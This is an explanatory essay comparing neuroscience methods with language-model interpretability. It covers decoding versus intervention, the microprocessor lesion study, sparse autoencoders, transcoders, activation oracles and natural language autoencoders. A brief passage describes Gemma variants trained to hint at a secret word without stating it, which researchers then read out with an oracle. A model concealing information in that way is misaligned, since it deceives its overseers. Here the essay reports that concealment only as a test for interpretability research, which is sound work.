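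In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. It got water for a correct turn and heard a burst of noise for a wrong one. The patch was sometimes faint or missing, but one side was more likely than the other for long runs of trials, so the mouse could make an informed guess.

Meshulam and colleagues tried to predict which way the mouse would turn the wheel from activity in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. They succeeded in many regions, including parts of the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. But a mouse usually turns the wheel according to where the patch is, so a decoder for choice might be detecting the patch. To control for this, they compared trials that differed only in the choice. They found that 4% of all neurons still responded to the choice,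 while a similar test found that 0.5% responded to the side of the patch. The team could also decode the speed of the wheel in 163 of the 201 regions. They could decode whether the mouse had received its reward in nearly all of them, though much of the reward signal probably comes from licking.

The researchers checked these results with a test that has the same purpose as a control task. Recordings drift over a session, for example because the electrodes move slightly, and two slowly drifting quantities can seem related when they are not. To check the decoding of the patch's side, the researchers generated artificial sessions with the same statistics as the real ones, and confirmed that activity predicted the real sequence of sides better than the artificial ones. For wheel speed, they used the movements from other sessions, including those of other mice. Decoders could partly predict even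 these movements, because wheel turns tend to have a similar speed profile, so the researchers corrected the real scores for this.

The choice signals appeared before the wheel moved, so they cannot be sensations caused by turning it. They could come from making the decision, preparing the movement, or receiving a copy of a command issued elsewhere. The movement signals have even more possible sources, including touch and general arousal. Meshulam and colleagues say they could not determine from their data whether the brain systems make specific contributions to the decision, but that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves the behaviour. That is reasonable if "serves" means carrying signals related to the behaviour. If it means helping to cause the behaviour, the recordings can't rule out such a model, because a decision made in a few regions and then broadcast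 to the others would also be decodable almost everywhere.

Brain activity can be more widespread than a behaviour requires. Meshulam and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers silenced regions thought to take part in decisions and saw little change in behaviour. In flies, activating small, defined groups of neurons is enough to produce courtship or aggression, but *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* notes that locomotion often comes with much more widespread activity than it needs.

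### Changing the activity

*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, uses the Parkinson's drug L-DOPA to illustrate the difference between predicting and causing. The drug relieves symptoms and can cause headaches, so a headache may predict relief. But taking a painkiller for the headache does not bring the symptoms back. Similarly, researchers can find out whether a system uses a piece of information by changing that information and watching what happens.

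Neuroscientists make lesions, as Lashley did, or control cells with light (optogenetics), as in the engram experiments. The counterpart of a lesion in artificial networks is ablation, in which researchers replace an activation with zero, its average or its value for another input. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another, as Meng and colleagues did to trace facts. Neuroscience has no close counterpart to patching, because nobody can record the exact activity of a whole brain area and put it back later.

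Interventions often give different results from decoding. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), as described by Shi and colleagues, found single neurons that detected French text in language models of different sizes. Ablating such a neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

The size of a signal is also a poor guide to its importance. At one site in a language model, Braun and colleagues (2024) found that the direction along which activity varied most had almost no effect on the output after the first token. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers used a linear approximation to split a model's vectors for concepts into a small component, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a large remainder. When they swapped the small components of two concepts, the new concept appeared among the model's top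 five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders. The model was proprietary, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

Interventions can mislead too. The small effect of the French neuron in the larger model may mean that the neuron is unimportant, or that other neurons carry the same information. If two units carry the same signal, either 0 or 1, and the output is the larger of the two, removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both sets the output to zero. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 50 units have more than 10¹⁵ subsets. According to The Transmitter, fully understanding a circuit can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and even an approximate understanding can be intractable.

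A system can also compensate for damage. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced the motor cortex of rats that had learned a skilled movement, and the skill broke down. But after permanent lesions to the same area, the skill recovered without further training. Other brain areas may have taken over, or they may never have needed the motor cortex and only been disturbed by the sudden loss of its signals. The motor cortex would therefore have seemed essential or irrelevant depending on whether researchers only silenced it temporarily or only tested the rats long after a lesion. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one layer of a language model, later layers partly compensated within the same run.

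A third problem is that an intervention can put the system into a state that never occurs naturally. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 how this can make activation patching identify the wrong part of a network. For example, a network might have three hidden units and an input that is either −1 or 1. Units 1 and 2 copy the input, and unit 3 is always zero. The output is *x*₁ + 2*x*₃, so unit 2 has no effect on it, and unit 3 would affect it if it were ever active.

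| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, input −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Run B, input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run A, patched along one direction | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run A, with units 2 and 3 copied in full | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the third row, a researcher patches only the direction (0, 0.71, 0.71), which lies halfway between the axes of units 2 and 3. Activity along it is −0.71 in run A and 0.71 in run B. Adding the difference of 1.41 to run A raises both units by 1, and the output switches completely to that of run B. The network actually carries the input to the output through unit 1, but this result makes it look as though it uses the patched direction. The patch used information from a unit with no effect on the output to activate a unit that is normally silent. Copying both units in full, as in the last row, does not change the output, which reveals the mistake.

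### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer in advance, so they cannot easily tell when a method gives a wrong one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record every transistor and remove any of them. They treated the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviour.

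*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that many programs could use, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these results that some are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

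Recording single transistors was no more informative. The activity of some varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, much as a visual neuron's activity varies with its stimulus. But the five examples that Jonas and Kording present had no direct role in setting that brightness. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

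Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The chip does use both signals, so the method had found something true and important, but this did not explain how the processor computes. A student of electrical engineering would explain that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers from temporary stores to an arithmetic unit. The student could then describe how logic gates add the numbers and how transistors make up the gates. None of the methods produced an explanation like this, even with complete data.

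One objection is that brains differ from microprocessors. Neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors, and brains evolved rather than being designed. Jonas and Kording accept this, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is smaller, has one kind of part and behaves the same way every time. This is a good reply to anyone who expects more data alone to explain the brain, but a weaker argument that lesions are equally misleading in brains. The processor sends very different tasks through the same few general-purpose circuits, while some brain areas are more specialised. The three games were also a crude test, since each uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording concede that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation.

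*A dynamical perspective*, a 2024 paper on gene activity in single cells, extends the criticism to its own field, arguing that it may also have rich data but no satisfying account of the mechanisms. According to The Transmitter, neuroscientists still use the same tools mainly because they have not yet found better ones.

### A ladder of claims

Shi and colleagues distinguish six kinds of claim that researchers make about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence:

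| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The activity contains the feature | Some decoder predicts it better than a method that ignores the activity |
| 2. The feature is accessible | A stated type of decoder, such as a linear one, reads it to within a stated error |
| 3. Researchers have identified the feature | They recover its actual direction, apart from order, sign and scale |
| 4. A reconstruction can replace the activity | The system behaves the same after the replacement |
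| 5. The system uses the feature | Changing it changes behaviour through the proposed route |
| 6. The features explain the computation | The account predicts the effects of changes that the researchers did not use to build it |

The brain-wide map supports the first claim for choice in many regions, but recordings alone can't support the fifth in any of them. In the three-unit network, patching one direction changes the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use, so it only appears to support the fifth claim.

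The claims are in order of ambition, but Shi and colleagues point out that one claim does not always imply those below it or lead to those above it. For example, the length of a film review could be read from the network and had a known direction, but the network did not use it. Later layers may also use a feature without recovering its value as accurately as the second claim requires. A reconstruction can preserve a model's output while producing it by a different computation, which would satisfy the fourth claim but not the sixth.

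The list does not include a convincing description of a feature, because almost any direction in activation space will seem to have a meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people the sentences that most strongly activated single units in BERT, a language model from 2018. People found a common pattern in 80% of these sets, in 82% of the sets for random directions, and in only 14% of sets of random sentences. They found patterns even for random directions because sentences that lie close together in activation space tend to have something in common.

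The microprocessor shows how much the last two claims can differ. A "*Donkey Kong* transistor" is necessary for *Donkey Kong* because the game won't start once the transistor is removed. But nobody could predict from the label alone how removing it would affect any other program. An engineer who knew that the transistor was part of an adder could work out which calculations would go wrong, even in programs not yet written.

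## Splitting activity into separate features

Researchers must choose a property before training a probe, so probes cannot reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few entries of a learned dictionary, needs no labels. Researchers try to work out afterwards what each entry represents. If a layer represents many rare features as overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, the dictionary might recover the individual features.

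### How a sparse autoencoder works

A dictionary has *M* entries, usually many times the number of units in the layer. Each entry has a direction *d*ᵢ, a vector of length 1. For an activation vector *h*, the autoencoder takes two steps:

1. The encoder computes a value for every entry, *z*ᵢ = ReLU(*u*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ). The weights *u*ᵢ and the offset *b*ᵢ are learned, and the ReLU lets most entries stay inactive.
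2. The decoder adds up the directions of the active entries, *ĥ* = *c* + *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*_M*d*_M, where *c* is a learned constant vector.

Training leaves the original network alone and adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*_M)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activity of the code, with a weight, λ, that the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, a dictionary with two entries per unit, one for positive and one for negative values, could reconstruct every vector perfectly and reveal nothing new.

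In the pentagon code, where five features share two units, a good encoder would measure how far *h* extends along each of the five directions, subtract 0.31, set negative results to zero and multiply positive ones by 1.45. An input with only feature 1 active then gives the code (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the decoder returns *h* exactly. Training has to find the five directions from the activations alone.

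The penalty also distorts the code by shrinking its values. If an entry's true value is *f* and no other entry is active, the loss is (*f* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = *f* − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a true value of 1 becomes 0.9, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero. Later designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values for each input.

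The idea comes from research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary of patterns that could rebuild any small patch of a natural photograph from only a few entries. The entries they found were short edges at particular positions and tilts, much like the stimuli that excite simple cells in the visual cortex. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as superposition under a different name. Olshausen and Field found the code for each patch by a gradual search, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes it in one step. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues preferred the autoencoder, although it is the weaker method, partly because a search might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

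### Labelling the entries

The entries in a trained dictionary are directions without labels. Researchers usually label them the way OpenAI labelled neurons in 2023, by asking a language model to describe what activates each one. Another model then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the entry. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 passages that activated the entry and 50 random ones that did not.

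Labels that are too broad can pass this test. If an entry responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge, the label "San Francisco" would score almost as well as the correct one, because random text rarely mentions the city. The test also covers only what activates the entry. To find out how the entry affects the output, researchers clamp it, holding its value at a chosen level while the model runs, and check whether the output changes as expected from the label.

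### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train networks in which each neuron had one meaning, by letting very few neurons be active at once. This failed even when only one neuron could be active. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two of the features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours a neuron with two unrelated meanings.

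They turned to autoencoders instead, and trained them on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 feed-forward neurons. The dictionary of features they studied most closely had 4,096 entries. One of the model's neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, whereas dictionary entries responded to single categories such as DNA sequences or Arabic script. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

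In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then tested the method on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. When the researchers clamped this entry to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

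Another entry responded to errors in computer code. It was active for the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. Clamping it to a high value on correct code made the model produce a false error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug. Together, these results are better evidence for the label than the bridge experiment, because clamping changed a specific response, whether the model predicts an error, in both directions. In all these experiments, though, the clamped values were well outside the normal range, so the results show an entry's possible effects more clearly than its usual ones.

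The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own entry depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. The team estimated that representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion working entries. About 65% of the entries in their largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

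### Whether people find the features clearer than neurons

In the 2023 study, one member of the team judged how interpretable the features and neurons were. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a larger test on ResNet50, an image classifier, in *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024). They recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the practice and attention checks. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction and nine that barely did. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones, so they had a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

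| Experiment | Correct for learned directions | Correct for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Contrasting images from more similar categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Photographs combined with synthetic images | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The advantage was larger in deeper layers. Removing a learned direction also lowered the network's score for an image more than removing a neuron did, except in the earliest layers.

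For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most and rebuilt the layer's activity from ten directions, allowing no negative numbers in the code or the directions. They did not use a sparse autoencoder. They tested only the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten, so the comparison may make the method look better than it is. They also caution that sorting images correctly is only a loose proxy for understanding what the images share.

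### How the training objective shapes the dictionary

When a dictionary grows, one entry often splits into several. A "San Francisco" entry in the smallest Claude dictionary became two entries in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The new entries might reflect finer concepts in the model, but splitting can also occur when no finer concepts exist. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who used data drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed entries had a lower loss than the best two-entry dictionary over a wide range of penalties.

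The penalty can also make an entry miss cases it should cover, which researchers call absorption. Suppose "begins with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" has the direction (0, 1). The word "snake" produces the vector (1, 0), and "short" produces (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions needs two active entries for "short", each with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the second entry's direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, that entry alone can reconstruct "short" with a value of 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the "begins with S" entry no longer activates for "short". Someone who looked only at the words that do activate it would not notice the omission, because those words all begin with S.

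Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a case like this in the language model Gemma-2-2B. An entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a separate entry for that word carried the information about its first letter. A design called Matryoshka trains the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activations without the rest, so specialised entries cannot cover cases that the general ones miss. Shi and colleagues report that it cut the absorption rate in a first-letter test from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

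A dictionary also depends on its random starting weights. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries of 3,072 entries from different starting points and found that 94% of the entries in one had a counterpart in the other with an overlap of at least 0.7. However, two directions that overlap by 0.7 share only about half of their squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the entries that reappeared from run to run carried most of the useful information. The others changed individually but tended to lie in the same low-dimensional part of activation space. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest reporting agreement between directions separately from agreement between the spaces they span.

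Every dictionary also leaves part of the activity unexplained. Engels and colleagues (2025) measured this share in Gemma 2 9B for dictionaries of different sizes and fitted the curve 0.186 + 2.708 × *M*^(−0.317), where *M* is the number of entries. The curve gives 31% for 16,384 entries and 22% for about a million, and it flattens toward 18.6%, though that limit is an extrapolation. The unexplained part is not just noise, since larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones.

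A smaller residue does not necessarily mean a better account of what the network uses, because the first term of the loss rewards explaining large variations in activity whether or not they matter. In the case mentioned earlier, where the most variable direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token, an ordinary dictionary had 593 entries in a cluster around that direction, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had two.

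### Good scores without learning

A high score doesn't show that a dictionary has found what a network learned, because dictionaries for untrained networks can score well too. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many of the comparisons, especially with the larger models, the labels predicted activations about as well as they did for the trained model. A random network still turns each word into a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find entries for particular words. But the entries differed in an important way that the scores did not measure. In the later layers of the trained models, entries responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, whereas entries from the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

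Researchers can tell trained networks from random ones when they know what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer trained on chess moves and tried to reconstruct the board from dictionary entries. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, against 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a random transformer, so they had captured real knowledge of the board. They missed some of it, since linear probes scored 0.98.

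Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, three of four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. With more realistic data, where some features were much rarer than others, the same three designs explained 71% of the variance and recovered 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%.

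They then trained dictionaries on real language models while holding parts of them at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal ones. The closest matches came from dictionaries whose directions had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This limit is fairly loose, because a direction can satisfy it and still overlap by 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in this model typically overlap by about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score fell to about 0.6 in another. The results are a strong reason to distrust small differences in these scores, but a weaker reason to think that dictionaries learn nothing from training. Korznikov and colleagues present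 them as a criticism of the tests, not as a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

### From features to computation

Even a perfect dictionary would describe a layer's activity without explaining how the network computes the next layer's activity. The feed-forward block between the two layers combines its input values differently for different inputs. A transcoder replaces this block with a simpler approximation. It takes the block's input and reconstructs its output from a few active entries, so each entry reads from a direction *u* and writes to a direction *d*.

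Since the residual stream adds up what each layer writes, the direct contribution of entry *i* to a later entry *j* is

*z*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ)

If *d*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ is 0.5 and entry *i* has a value *z*ᵢ of 4, entry *i* adds 2 to the sum that determines whether entry *j* is active. Only *z*ᵢ depends on the input, while *d*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ comes from the transcoders' weights. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt as arrows between active entries, leading from the input tokens to the predicted next token. Researchers have used such graphs to study, for example, how Claude adds two numbers.

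The graphs explain the imitation, which may differ from the original. Researchers therefore add error nodes that supply whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Shi and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, 61% of the paths through the graphs, weighted by strength, avoided the error nodes when each transcoder entry could write to several later layers, compared with 37% when it could write to only one. A transformer uses attention to move information between token positions. The graphs treat attention as fixed, so they do not show why the model drew on one word and not another. Researchers at Anthropic judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

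A graph should also help predict the effects of interventions that nobody used to build it. In a preliminary test from May 2026, a language model saw three to five similar-looking entries and had to choose the one that would steer a prompt. Its predictions were poor, but they improved when it had information about the connections between entries. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 from examples of what activated each entry and 0.381 when it also saw which later entries each one affected.

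It is also unclear how much splitting activity into features simplifies the account. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that about 100 autoencoder entries explained most of a small model's behaviour when matching verbs to their subjects, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Arora and colleagues, cited earlier, found no such advantage over neurons.

### Splitting the weights

Weight decomposition works on the network's own weights, not on an imitation. It splits them into simple parts that add up to the original weights, as aa′ and bb′ add up to W in the four-unit store. But cc′ and dd′ also add up to W, so the sum alone doesn't determine which parts to choose. These methods therefore also require that only a few parts matter for any one input.

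If the store's usual inputs are a and b, applying this requirement gives the right split. When the input is a, the part bb′ contributes nothing, so deleting it doesn't change the output. In the other split, cc′ contributes (4, 0, 0, −4) and dd′ contributes (0, 4, −4, 0), so both parts are needed. Identifying the right split therefore requires knowing the typical inputs as well as the weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) applied a method of this kind to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. During training, the method searches for combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal does harm, which penalises decompositions that only appear to work. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of parts in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 even when eight times as many were available, whereas the number of active transcoder entries grew with the size of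 the dictionary. The stable count is some evidence that the parts belong to the network and don't depend on how many are made available. However, a longer search still found combinations of "unimportant" parts whose removal changed the output drastically. Researchers have also not shown that the method works on models close to the size of current commercial ones.

### Recordings from brains

A Harvard team adapted sparse autoencoders to neural recordings in a method called DUNL, which it published in *Neuron* in March 2025. Ba (2025) describes the method in *Mechanistic Interpretability*. DUNL models a neuron's average firing rate as a sum of response shapes. The dictionary contains the shapes, and the sparse code contains the times when each shape starts and its strength at each of those times.

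A dopamine neuron may respond both to an event's salience (how noticeable it is) and to its value. The two responses can overlap in time, so a measure of total firing mixes them. DUNL separated them in single neurons on single trials, without averaging over many. It also detected several events at once in the thalamus during whisker stimulation, and identified different responses in the olfactory cortex to pulses of odour.

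DUNL and the language-model versions are all sparse autoencoders, but DUNL separates responses within a neuron over time, while the language-model versions separate features spread over many units at one moment. Brain components are also harder to check by intervention, because using light to make a dopamine neuron fire does not switch on its response to value while leaving its response to salience unchanged. Ba leaves open whether the components are the true ones and notes that a person usually has to label them.

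Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to artificial networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp. They changed dictionary entries so that a probe would classify abnormal recordings as normal, then measured the effect on other properties. They could change some properties selectively, but age and disease were so entangled that suppressing one also affected the other.

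### Whether the dictionaries are useful

Researchers hoped to use dictionaries to monitor models for particular concepts and control their behaviour, but simpler methods have usually done better when the concept is known in advance. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, and several that learned from labelled examples detected the concepts better than autoencoder entries did. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested conditions that might have favoured dictionaries, such as scarce data or unreliable labels, and found that ordinary linear probes still did better on average in each one.

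The results for steering were similar. On a scale from 0 to 2 combining the presence of the concept with the fluency and relevance of the answer, asking the model to mention the concept scored 0.894. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239, and using autoencoder entries scored 0.165. Part of the problem was choosing the right entry. Shi and colleagues report that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved steering by using labelled examples to choose entries. The results approached those of a standard method of retraining the model but were still worse than asking.

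Defenders can point to tasks where dictionaries helped. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from text in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. A person then read the passages that activated the 67 most relevant dictionary entries and switched off 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off random entries had no effect. In a larger model, it rose only from 18% to 50%. The researchers didn't compare this method with the obvious alternative, removing a direction trained to detect gender.

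According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers had given up hope by 2026 that one technique would explain everything, partly because different teams produced conflicting dictionaries for the same model and seemingly precise features turned out to be vague. The best remaining argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, such as a general detector of errors in code. Tests on named concepts cannot measure this advantage, and Shi and colleagues found no study that had measured it directly.

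## Translating internal activity into sentences

Researchers can train a language model to describe a whole activation vector in English, instead of labelling dictionary entries one by one. Neuroscientists do something similar when they turn brain recordings into sentences. The results are easy to read, but the model that writes them has already learned a lot about the world and about how sentences usually go, so a convincing description may depend little on the activity it is supposed to describe.

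### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about the activations of another model, the target. It usually starts as a copy of the target. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) gave the oracle some placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text was positive. At each placeholder in an early layer, they scaled one of the target's activation vectors to match the length of the oracle's own vector, then added it to that vector. They did not give the oracle the target's input text.

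Training requires questions whose answers the researchers already know. They used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the target's instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that had produced the activations, a task that works with any text and needs no labels.

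One test used 20 versions of the model Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle had never received activations from these altered versions, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internal activity.

An oracle can also answer correctly without reading any knowledge stored in the target model. If it can recover the words "United States" from the activations, it can supply "dollar" from its own stored knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier kind of model trained to read activations with an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B given only the original text. Both averaged 64% on six kinds of factual question.

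A better test uses facts that only the target has learned. When Li and colleagues taught targets about fictional people with made-up attributes, the readers they tested answered none of the questions correctly. They then taught such facts to the reader but not the target. The trained reader gave the correct answer 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, though the target's activations could not have contained that answer. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

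The broader training of activation oracles helps somewhat. In a similar test with 100 fictional people, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Those three open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so their oracles extracted only a small part of what the models had learned. The oracles also often gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt, because Karvonen and colleagues had not trained them to express uncertainty.

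### A round trip through English

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, does not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the target:

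1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector *h* in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt. It writes a description, *z*, usually four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z*, takes its own activation vector at the last token, and applies a learned linear transformation to produce an estimate, *ĥ*.

Training reduces the average of |*h* − *ĥ*|². The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

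1 − (average |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average |*h* − *h̄*|²)

Here *h̄* is the mean activation vector. An NLA that always returned the mean would score 0, and one with a quarter of that error would score 0.75.

An unmodified copy of the target cannot serve as the verbalizer because it has never received a vector from a later layer in place of a word, and it responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to write this summary from the target's activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After the warm start, the pair typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

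The main training then uses the reconstruction error. The reconstructor can learn from this error directly, through small changes to its weights. The verbalizer can't, because each word is either chosen or not, so a gradual correction can't pass back through the text. It learns by reinforcement learning instead. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each, and training makes the descriptions that gave lower error more likely. A penalty keeps the writing close to the style of the warm start. In three Claude models, the share of variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

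### Changing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original estimate from the edited one. They then scaled the difference and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the scaled difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

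The experiment is good evidence that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer described that activation correctly, because a researcher could have typed both versions by hand and subtracted them the same way. And the added vector may have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing a plan.

A second experiment avoids the last problem. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting difference to Claude's activation, it gave odd numbers much more often, though the edit didn't specify a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the description captured what Claude believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural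 Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the added vector may work like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. If so, the result would be the same whether the original activation was a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

### Why a false description can score well

Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "Peru" and "Norway" everywhere it uses them. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, every estimate *ĥ* and the score stay the same, but everything the NLA writes about either country is now false. The four-unit store had the same kind of ambiguity, since two different pairs of memories produced identical weights. Only the warm start and the penalty on changes of style tie the NLA's words to their usual meanings.

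Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it. For example, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions from Chalnev's version were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev concluded only that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations more accurately.

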